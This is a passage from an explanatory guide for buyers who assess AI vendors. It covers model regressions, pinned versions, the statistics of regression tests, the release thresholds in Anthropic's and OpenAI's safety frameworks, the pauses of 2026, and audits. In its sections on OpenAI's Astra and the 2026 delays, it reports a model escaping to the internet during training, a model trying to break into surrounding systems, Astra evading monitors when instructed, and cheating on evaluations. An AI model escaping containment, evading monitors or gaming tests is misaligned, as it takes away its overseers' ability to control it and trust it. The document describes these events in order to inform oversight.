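- A code change deployed in the same week exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. As a result, the system sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word.

Anthropic's tests did not pick up what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Reviews triggered only by a new model or further training would have missed all of these faults. A rule that server changes require the same tests as model changes might have caught the second and third faults, provided the tests were sensitive enough. The routing error had the best chance of being caught by an investigation triggered by complaints, or by constant testing of the live service, which Anthropic said it would introduce. A buyer could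 hardly have found it early, because only about 15 of 1,900 test requests sent in mid-August would have gone to the wrong servers.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a comparable account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, after users complained that its coding agent had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product. On March 4, it had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. A change on March 26 was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to be brief, which made its code worse.

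Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality from the prompt change. One test showed a 3% drop only after Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed one line of the prompt at a time. A rule that prompt changes trigger a new review would therefore have helped only if it had required the broader set. The memory bug had passed human and automated code review. When Anthropic later gave its AI reviewer the change along with the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic chose the lower reasoning setting deliberately, so tests of whether the software worked would not have flagged it. A vendor needs to evaluate any change to a default setting and tell customers about it.

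None of the three accounts blames AI-written code, so they are evidence about triggers and not about the dangers of AI-generated development work.

### Pinned versions and their limits

A pinned version is a model version that the vendor does not change while the customer uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell dated versions through their APIs, and a customer that requests one should keep getting the same model as newer ones come out. For a high-stakes use, pinning is the simplest protection against an update like the one to GPT‑4o, because the customer chooses when to switch versions.

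However, pinning fixes only the model. Customers who had pinned Claude Sonnet 4 were still exposed to the server faults of August 2025. The developer can also change a safety filter or a default setting. For example, a new default in Anthropic's API led Gray Swan to mislabel its test results. And if the buyer uses an application vendor's product, the vendor can change its own prompts and code daily, even if the model is pinned. The buyer usually can't pin anything in such a product, so it should ask whether the vendor does.

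Pinned versions also expire. Anthropic says in its documentation that it gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. A buyer that needs four months to assess a new model can't finish in 60 days, so it should start when the successor is released. It can also have a notice period written into the contract. The oldest version isn't always the safest, because it lacks later corrections. A reasonable policy is to pin the version, test each successor soon after its release, and switch once it passes.

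### How large a regression test must be

A regression test checks whether a new version does worse than the old one on the same kind of work. For example, a buyer could use one to check whether an update to a contract-checking tool has raised the share of liability clauses it wrongly fails to flag from 4% to 6%. For a firm with 10,000 such clauses a year, that increase would mean 200 more missed clauses.

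The number of test items needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so the test will report a difference in 5% of cases where there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 4% to 6%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0948 / 0.0004, or about 1,900 items per version. For a rise from 4% to 10%, it gives about 280. Small changes take many more items to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the error rates. If a person needs five minutes to grade an answer, 280 items take 23 hours per version and 1,900 take 158.

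These figures assume that each version gets different items. A buyer that gives both versions the same items can usually use fewer, because some clauses are hard for any model and neither version can get more of them by chance. Only the items on which the two versions differ provide evidence of a change.

For example, suppose the old version misses 4% of the clauses. The new version still misses three quarters of those (3% of all clauses) and catches the rest (1%), but it also misses another 3% that the old version caught. Its error rate is 6%, but the two versions differ on only 4% of the items. By the standard formula for paired results, about 780 items are then enough, each run on both versions. The buyer should expect about 23 new errors and 8 corrected ones among them. The sample can be this small only because the two versions make many of the same errors. If their errors were unrelated,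 the buyer would again need nearly 1,900 items.

Models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The buyer should therefore run the old version twice before the comparison, to see how often its answers differ. If they differ on 4% of items, a 4% difference between the old and new versions is little evidence that the new version behaves differently, unless most of the differences are new errors.

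An average can hide a serious fault in one kind of case. If French clauses make up 1% of the test and the new version misses all of them, the overall error rate will rise by only about one percentage point. The buyer should read the new errors one by one, which takes little time when there are only 23, and add more test items of the kinds where mistakes would do the most harm.

The buyer can also run the test every month on the pinned version and compare the results with the saved ones. Since the model should be the same, a clear drop suggests a problem with the servers, the settings or the vendor's own code. But each run has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop when nothing has changed, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 12 months is about 26%. The buyer should therefore repeat the test on items it hasn't used before, prior to complaining to the vendor.

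## Asking what would slow or stop a release

A regression test protects customers only if a bad result can delay the release. Suppose a payroll vendor has promised a new version to its largest customer, and two days before launch it finds that this version gets twice as many payslips wrong as the old one. If the vendor hasn't already decided how many errors are too many, its staff will probably find reasons to go ahead. Setting a release threshold lets the vendor make that decision before anyone knows which launch it will delay.

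### The six parts of a threshold

A buyer can ask about six parts of any threshold: what the vendor measures, the level that counts as failure, who measures it, who decides, what then happens, and who may grant an exception. The payroll vendor's rule could be:

"We run every update on 2,000 test payslips. If more than 12 come out wrong, we hold the update until we have fixed the cause and a new run passes. The head of customer support runs the test and makes the decision. Only the chief executive can grant an exception, in writing, and it lasts 14 days."

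A rule that lacks one of these parts is easy to get around. "We monitor accuracy closely" sets no level, so the vendor can argue for releasing an update with 40 wrong payslips as easily as one with 12. "We escalate serious failures" sets no consequence, so the vendor can send an email about the failure and release the update an hour later. A vendor that says it allows no exceptions has probably not thought about who would make one, and somebody will want one the first time a security hole needs fixing overnight.

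### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Model developers publish their most important thresholds in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as one of the elements these frameworks share. The thresholds concern disasters. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is the closest thing to a public promise about when AI-generated development work would make them slow down.

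The table applies the six parts to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, and to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI ("Critical" level) |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer measures | Whether its models could replace its research staff, or how fast AI is improving | Whether a model outperforms human research scientists, or how fast new model generations arrive |
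| Level | Replacement of all research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or progress at double the normal rate with automation as a plausible cause | A "superhuman" research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Who measures | Anthropic's own experts | OpenAI's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
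| What then happens | More safeguards and reporting, and a delay in some circumstances | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Who may grant an exception | No stated procedure, but the board can change the policy | Leadership can reject the group's advice, and OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them |

Anthropic's doubling is demanding because it requires two normal years of progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective computing power by 9. At double the rate, a year would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

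METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, which is right at this level. That doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because Anthropic compares progress with the fastest it saw over at least three model generations developed without much help from AI, and also considers whether the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A customer can reasonably ask what Anthropic itself has concluded, and when.

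OpenAI has a lower level, "High", for models that help its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Reaching it requires stronger security but no delay. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the next level, Critical, comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress could build up before its speed test is met. That figure depends on what "several months" means, which OpenAI doesn't define. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring 15 months of progress, and three years' worth would take about seven months. The other test for Critical, a superhuman research agent, might stop development sooner.

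The post proposes halting when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, reaches two months, or about 330 working hours. That limit would be easier to check, but METR's estimates for GPT‑5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. The same test runs could therefore place a developer far from the limit or close to it.

Google DeepMind publishes a comparable document, the Frontier Safety Framework. A buyer whose product runs on Gemini can apply the same six questions to the current version.

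### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that no longer includes a promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do.

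Anthropic reasoned that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If it stopped and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

Anthropic now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, and only for models past its AI-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will wait for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind.

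That is a serious weakness, because a developer is under most pressure to cut corners when it is in a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it was preparing for had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before any rival had forced it to. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company is free to do that, so a customer shouldn't count it as a commitment.

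The change has some merit, because a pledge that Anthropic expected to break would have been worth little, and it is better that customers know. Anthropic must also explain in its regular risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case for going ahead depends largely on what rivals are doing anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

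### Thresholds that move as models approach them

Anthropic has also repeatedly changed its threshold for AI research. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, with a lower level for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of progress. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), it concluded on February 10, 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that confidently ruling out that level was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says adding earlier thresholds may be sensible.

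In April Anthropic clarified that "double the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

These changes may well be honest attempts to measure something difficult. Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk even though its policy didn't require one, so outsiders still got the information that the lower threshold would have produced. But a customer who had relied on the entry-level threshold in January would have found it gone by summer. Anthropic keeps the old versions on its website, but its page lists copies with the changes marked for only some of them, and not for the February rewrite. A buyer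 should ask any vendor for both the old text and a record of what changed.

OpenAI changed its framework in a similar direction in April 2025. It had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025), but would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival already had. The new framework requires OpenAI to confirm the rival's release, admit publicly that it is relaxing its safeguards, keep them stricter than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

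A threshold can also be too vague to enforce. In February 2026, OpenAI faced a complaint that it had released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity, without safeguards its framework required. For such models, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". But the description of the risk next to that requirement refers to models that can also work for long periods without direction, so the requirement could apply to every High model or only to the more autonomous ones. The wording had already puzzled a sympathetic reader in 2025, whose forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed the requirement with the word "probably" after it.

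A buyer can avoid this kind of dispute by asking the vendor to apply its rule to a recent release, step by step.

### What OpenAI did when a model reached its limit

GPT‑6 Astra tested OpenAI's framework. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model could find unknown security flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it on September 3.

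In this case, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only part of the work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By August 18, some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained on hold.

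An outsider can't easily tell whether this complied with the rule, because the rule never described the safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. The update was not ready when Astra came close, and OpenAI was still rewriting the document in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So OpenAI worked out what its threshold required after a model had probably crossed it. The April 2025 text appears to be the latest published version.

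There is a good case that the threshold worked anyway. It made OpenAI delay its most valuable product and strengthen its protections. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

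OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to. OpenAI judged that better behaviour and extra monitoring made up for this, which may be right, but the overview does not specify how large a decline would have stopped the release. A buyer can ask any vendor, "Which of your measures got worse in this version, and how much worse would they have had to get for you to delay the release?"

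### The delays of 2026

OpenAI has described its delays in unusual detail, so its record is the easiest to compare with its rules.

| What OpenAI delayed | What prompted the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of its newest models | The Hugging Face incident, along with early evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | Higher safety and security requirements for training | Until August 28 |
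| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security | The Critical threshold in cybersecurity | Varied by job |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model that reached the internet during training in September | 11 days |
| Release of GPT‑6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet safety standards | Not stated |

These delays were expensive and not merely for show. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the requirements, however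 long that took.

*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on September 20 a model in training used a configuration error to get around the barriers between it and the internet. OpenAI stopped training, then set teams of agents to look for other ways out. They found several, including previously unknown flaws in open-source software. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1.

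However, only the restrictions on Astra clearly came from a threshold that OpenAI had published in advance. The two-week pause followed an attack on another company, and the 11-day pause followed an escape. A customer can infer that OpenAI is willing to stop after something has gone wrong, but can't predict what would make it stop before then.

GPT‑6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) gives it as an example of a model held back to allow more time to meet safety standards. If OpenAI acted on its own tests before any harm occurred, that would be better evidence that its controls work than a pause after an incident. To judge this, a buyer would need to know which standard the model failed and by how much.

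OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September it was still calling them an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A customer could therefore ask which current models have a safety case.

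### Fixed rules or judgement

Vendors have good reasons to want some discretion. A fixed test can miss a new danger or block a harmless product. Deadlines can also do damage. Anthropic once had to evaluate its models every three months. It found that this rushed the work, finished one round three days late, and extended the interval to six months, which looks like a sensible correction. A payroll vendor may likewise find that 5 of an update's 13 test failures came from wrong answers in the test itself, and holding back the update would not benefit any customer.

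The argument that rivals would continue anyway has some force for the largest developers. If one of them stops for a year and the others continue, the world may be no safer, and the most careful company has lost its influence. But every developer can say this about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. The argument is also a poor reason for an ordinary vendor to avoid a delay. A payroll company that delays an update by a week may lose a sale, but its customers still have a working version.

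Discretion is a problem because vendors use it when a threshold is about to cost them money, and the people who decide are often those who promised the launch date. A vendor can allow for imprecise measurement by setting a stricter limit or running a larger test, so imprecision alone doesn't justify leaving everything to their judgment. On balance, a buyer should prefer a fixed rule with a written procedure for exceptions. The vendor can still overrule a bad test, but somebody has to sign for each exception, and the buyer can count them.

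### What happens when the result is unclear

The payroll vendor wants an error rate below 1%. In a test of 2,000 payslips, 1% would be 20 wrong payslips, but the vendor sets the limit at 12 to allow for chance. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the test would produce 12 or fewer errors only about 4% of the time, so a version that passes is very likely to have a true rate below 1%.

Another vendor might use the same 1% limit but block an update only when the test clearly shows that the rate is too high, which takes about 29 errors by the usual statistical standard. A version that gets 1.5% of payslips wrong would then pass about 40% of the time, but almost never under the stricter rule. Both vendors could truthfully tell a customer that their limit is 1%.

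The stricter rule would delay some versions that are good enough. A version with an error rate of 0.8% would fail about four times in five, and one with a rate of 0.5% would fail about one time in five. A larger test reduces both kinds of mistake, but someone has to prepare and check the extra payslips. The stricter rule seems worth the trouble for payroll, but probably not for meeting notes.

Repeated testing can undermine either rule. If the vendor reruns the test on new payslips without fixing anything, a version with a true error rate of 1% has about a one-in-three chance of passing the strict test at least once in ten attempts. The example rule therefore requires the vendor to fix the cause of a failure before retesting. The buyer should ask how many runs the last release needed.

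OpenAI applies the stricter principle to its own agents. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An application vendor could adopt the same default for an AI agent that makes payments.

### Smaller thresholds for ordinary products

Buyers are more likely to suffer from an update that went out with too many errors, or from a change that nobody had time to read, than from a model that can attack power stations. Few will ever need to know how their vendor would handle such a model. An application vendor can set thresholds for errors and unread changes without waiting for the model developer.

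| What the vendor measures | Possible limit | What then happens | How the vendor could meet the limit without improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | More than 12 wrong payslips in 2,000 | The update waits | Remove the hardest payslips from the test |
| Unresolved test failures | Any failed test of tax or bank transfers | The update waits | Label the failing test "unreliable" and skip it |
| Review backlog | More unread high-risk work than reviewers can read in a day | AI agents stop submitting high-risk changes | Approve changes faster |
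| Complaints | More than one customer in 1,000 reports a wrong payslip in a month | The vendor restores the previous version | Count several complaints as one |

The backlog limit is probably the least familiar. Suppose a vendor's reviewers have 300 hours a day, enough for 600 high-risk changes at half an hour each. If its AI agents submit 640 a day, the work takes 320 hours and the backlog grows by 20 hours a day. After 15 working days, the backlog equals a full day of reviewing. A limit makes the agents wait for the reviewers. Without one, the vendor will have to choose between late releases and quicker approvals, and may not notice that it has chosen.

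To check that a vendor isn't meeting these limits in the ways listed in the last column, the buyer can ask how many tests the vendor ran and skipped for each release, and how long reviewers spent on each change before and after the backlog fell.

The buyer should also ask an application vendor whether it would stay on an older model if a new one failed its tests. That works only until the developer retires the older model. A vendor that has planned for this will have tested a second developer's model, or will know which functions it would switch off.

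A developer's safeguards can interrupt an application too. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring may stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task that runs through the API will stop. If a payroll agent stops halfway through 5,000 bank transfers at night, somebody has to know which transfers were sent. The vendor should be able to show that it has tested this kind of interruption.

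### What to ask

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which result would stop a release? | "We only ship when we're confident." | A measure and a level for each serious kind of fault | The written rule, with a date before the last release |
| Who measures it, and who decides? | "The leadership team takes a view." | Named people who do not answer for the launch date | The signed decision for the last release |
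| What happens when the result is unclear? | "We look at the whole picture." | The release waits until a further test settles it | The last unclear result, and every test run that followed |
| When did this threshold last delay a release, and by how long? | "We would never release an unsafe product." | "In March, for nine days, because 17 of 2,000 payslips were wrong." | The planned and actual release dates, and both sets of results |
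| Who can grant an exception, and how often did they do so last year? | "We don't make exceptions." | A name, a number, and a reason and expiry date for each | The list of exceptions, including any still open |
| How has the threshold changed in the past year? | "We keep it under constant review." | The old and new levels, and how close the product was to the old one | Both versions, and the test results from the month before the change |

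The question about the last delay is the most useful one, because a good answer requires an event with dates, which a vendor can't supply by writing a better policy. A nine-day delay also shows that the vendor put the rule ahead of a launch plan at least once.

A vendor that has never delayed a release may still be honest. Its product may be very good, or the vendor may find faults before the final test. The buyer can check by asking for the test results of the last ten releases. Suppose they average ten wrong payslips in 2,000, an error rate of 0.5%. About one release in five should then have exceeded the limit of 12 by chance, and the probability that all ten passed at the first attempt is only about 10%. That could be luck, but the buyer should ask whether the ten results include every run. If the results were all 0 or 1, an unbroken record would be expected, and the vendor could tighten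 its limit without failing many more releases.

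## Using outside reviews, audits and certificates to check the answers

If the vendor replies that the ten results include every run, the buyer still has only the vendor's word for it. The buyer can get better proof for most of the questions so far, but this takes more work, so the buyer should know which kinds of proof a vendor could easily fake.

### Six kinds of proof

A statement is the easiest evidence to fake, because it can be a single sentence from someone who may not know the answer. A written policy can be made up in an afternoon, but a dated record is much harder to fake. A vendor that merges 2,000 changes a day collects about 44,000 approvals in a month of 22 working days. To invent that log, it would have to forge names, times and sizes that are consistent with each other, and few vendors would commit fraud on that scale to win one customer.

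A vendor can easily choose a flattering sample, so the buyer should choose which records to check. If a fifth of the vendor's release decisions are unsigned and the buyer picks ten at random, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten is unsigned (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the vendor picks the ten, it can include only signed decisions.

In a live demonstration, the vendor performs a task while the buyer watches and sets the details. For example, an engineer could try to merge an unapproved change to the tax rules during a video call. An outsider's examination is usually harder to fake than a demonstration, because a good examiner looks in places that the vendor didn't prepare. A continuing outside presence is the hardest to fake, since the vendor would have to keep up the pretence every day, including the week before a launch.

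| Proof | Human review | Evaluation tools | Renewed review | Release thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | What the vendor claims about its reviewers | Which graders it claims to use | Which changes it claims to retest | Which results it claims would stop a release |
| Policy | Which work needs a reader | Who may change a test | Which changes require which tests | The limit, and who decides |
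| Dated record | Who approved what, and how fast | Who changed the tests before the last release | Whether tests followed the last model change | How long the last delay lasted |
| Live demonstration | Whether an approver can explain a change | Whether the grader catches a wrong answer that the buyer supplies | Whether the vendor can restore the old version | Whether a failed test blocks a release |
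| Outsider's examination | Whether practice matches the log | Whether someone else gets the same scores | Whether any changes escaped testing | Whether the vendor followed its own rule |
| Continuing presence | Whether review gets thinner near a deadline | Whether staff alter tests under pressure | Whether unannounced changes are common | How the vendor handles exceptions |

Almost any buyer can get a statement and a policy. An important customer of an application vendor can probably also get records with the names removed and an hour's demonstration. It will rarely be able to send in its own auditor, so it will have to use reviews that others commissioned. An ordinary customer of a model developer will get little beyond what the developer and its outside evaluators publish. Only the largest developers have outside reviewers working inside the company.

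Evidence that is hard to fake can still be irrelevant to the buyer's question. An honest auditor may have examined data storage when the buyer wanted to know about code review. In that case, a month of approval logs would be more useful than the audit. This is the usual problem with the two documents that vendors offer most readily.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

A SOC 2 report describes an independent accounting firm's examination of a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security. The vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity, which concerns whether the system processes data completely and accurately. A payroll customer should check that the report includes processing integrity, because a report on security alone doesn't cover whether the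 payslips are right.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is much better evidence because the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the exceptions.

SOC 2's criteria require a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its software, whether a person or an AI wrote them. An auditor might take 25 changes and check that each has an approval. An engineer who gave sixty approvals in one morning would still pass, because the check doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code. If 1% of changes skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would have only a 22% chance of including at least one of them.

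SOC 2 does not require the vendor's evaluation tools to be independent of its model. Auditors can also list a vendor's suppliers without examining them, so the report on a contract-review tool, for example, may contain no tests of the company that trained the model.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company needs an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risk and of the effects on people, internal audits and regular reviews by management. The standard also lists controls for testing, the quality and origin of data, and suppliers. The company's "statement of applicability" records which controls it applies and why it leaves out the rest. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

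The certificate covers the management system and doesn't certify that any particular product works. A company could treat AI-written code that no one has read as a risk under the standard, and the auditor would then look at how the company handles that risk. But the standard doesn't specifically require a person to read the code. It requires the people who audit the management system internally to be impartial, but this requirement doesn't apply to an AI model that grades another model's answers.

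The buyer should ask for the full SOC 2 report, which vendors usually share under a confidentiality agreement, and for the ISO certificate's scope and statement of applicability. It can then ask, "Did the auditor's sample include changes that an AI agent wrote, and who approved them?", since the answer is unlikely to be in those documents.

### A test of process and product together

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) places ISO/IEC 42001 among the guides that organisations mainly use to govern themselves. The team at Carnegie Mellon University designed an examination for outsiders to carry out, which covers both how a company built a system and how well it works. Many existing methods cover only one of the two.

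The framework has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life
- interview questions for each group involved, including managers, developers, users and the people the system affects
- a "maturity matrix", which compares the company's methods and results with good practice at every stage
- a template for the final report, with recommendations

The interviews are the most promising part for a buyer. For example, a payroll vendor's manager might tell the assessor that a person reads every change to the tax rules, while an engineer says this applies only to large changes. The policy would not show this disagreement. The assessor can then ask for the approval log and find out who is right.

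The researchers tried the framework on two real systems: a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is comprehensive, works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They also learned from the pilots that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

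This evidence is encouraging but thin. Kim and colleagues ran both pilots themselves and acknowledge the need for longer and larger studies. They also treat it as widely accepted that a better process leads to a better system, and haven't tried to show it. Still, the materials are online, and a buyer making a high-stakes purchase could hire an assessor to use them on an application vendor and add questions about AI-generated development work to the developers' interviews.

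### Four levels of assurance for model developers

OpenAI and Google are harder for an outsider to examine than a payroll startup because they have many models, they keep most of the important facts secret, and a check of one product can miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on an audit of such a company.

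| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What can escape the auditor | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an API, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | In use |
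| 2, moderate | Months; samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice, ignored policies, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Years; full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major hidden training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; collusion between several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
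| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level 1. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading few of them.

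For a buyer, the important difference is between levels 1 and 2. A level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so a clean result is weak evidence that engineers read AI-written code. At level 2, the auditor compares release checklists and decision records with what staff say happens, repeats some of the company's own tests, and confirms that customers are using the model the audit covered. A level 2 audit would answer much of what a buyer wants to know about human review, evaluation tools and release thresholds.

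Any result can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and they want those conclusions to lapse when an assumption no longer holds. Readers could then use the list to tell when a new review is needed.

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A large developer can easily afford that, but a twelve-person startup can't. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. But they openly acknowledge that audits at the time could detect little.

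More access doesn't improve the tests themselves. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, explains that it is very difficult to use test results to learn much about how a model behaves outside the test setting.

### METR's review of a 16-person survey

One of METR's reviews shows how an outsider can find weaknesses in a vendor's evidence. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The argument relied mainly on the 16-person staff survey from the Opus 4.6 system card. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate to support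 it.

From March 6, a small team at METR read confidential material, including Anthropic's internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for faster AI progress, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers. The team could also use what it had learned from an earlier review, for which Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

METR disputed the design of Anthropic's staff survey. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 49%. The introduction also told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model belonged in a more dangerous category,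 which METR thought might have encouraged reassuring answers.

Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five of them had at first answered differently. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had misread the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, so Anthropic could properly claim that answer from only 15 participants. METR also noted that contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can bias the results, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

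METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't replace its researchers. METR replied that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose the direction of the research, and that this could be dangerous too.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed largely because it had tested the model itself and because the public had used the model for months without any credible claim that it had automated a scientific field.

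**What METR could not check.** METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It did not look deeply into Anthropic's choice to use AI research as an early warning for other sciences, because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons. It also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep so much of the evidence private.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. On May 8, METR (2026) published its original review along with an updated one that assumed Anthropic would correct the miscount, so readers could see both the error and the expected correction.

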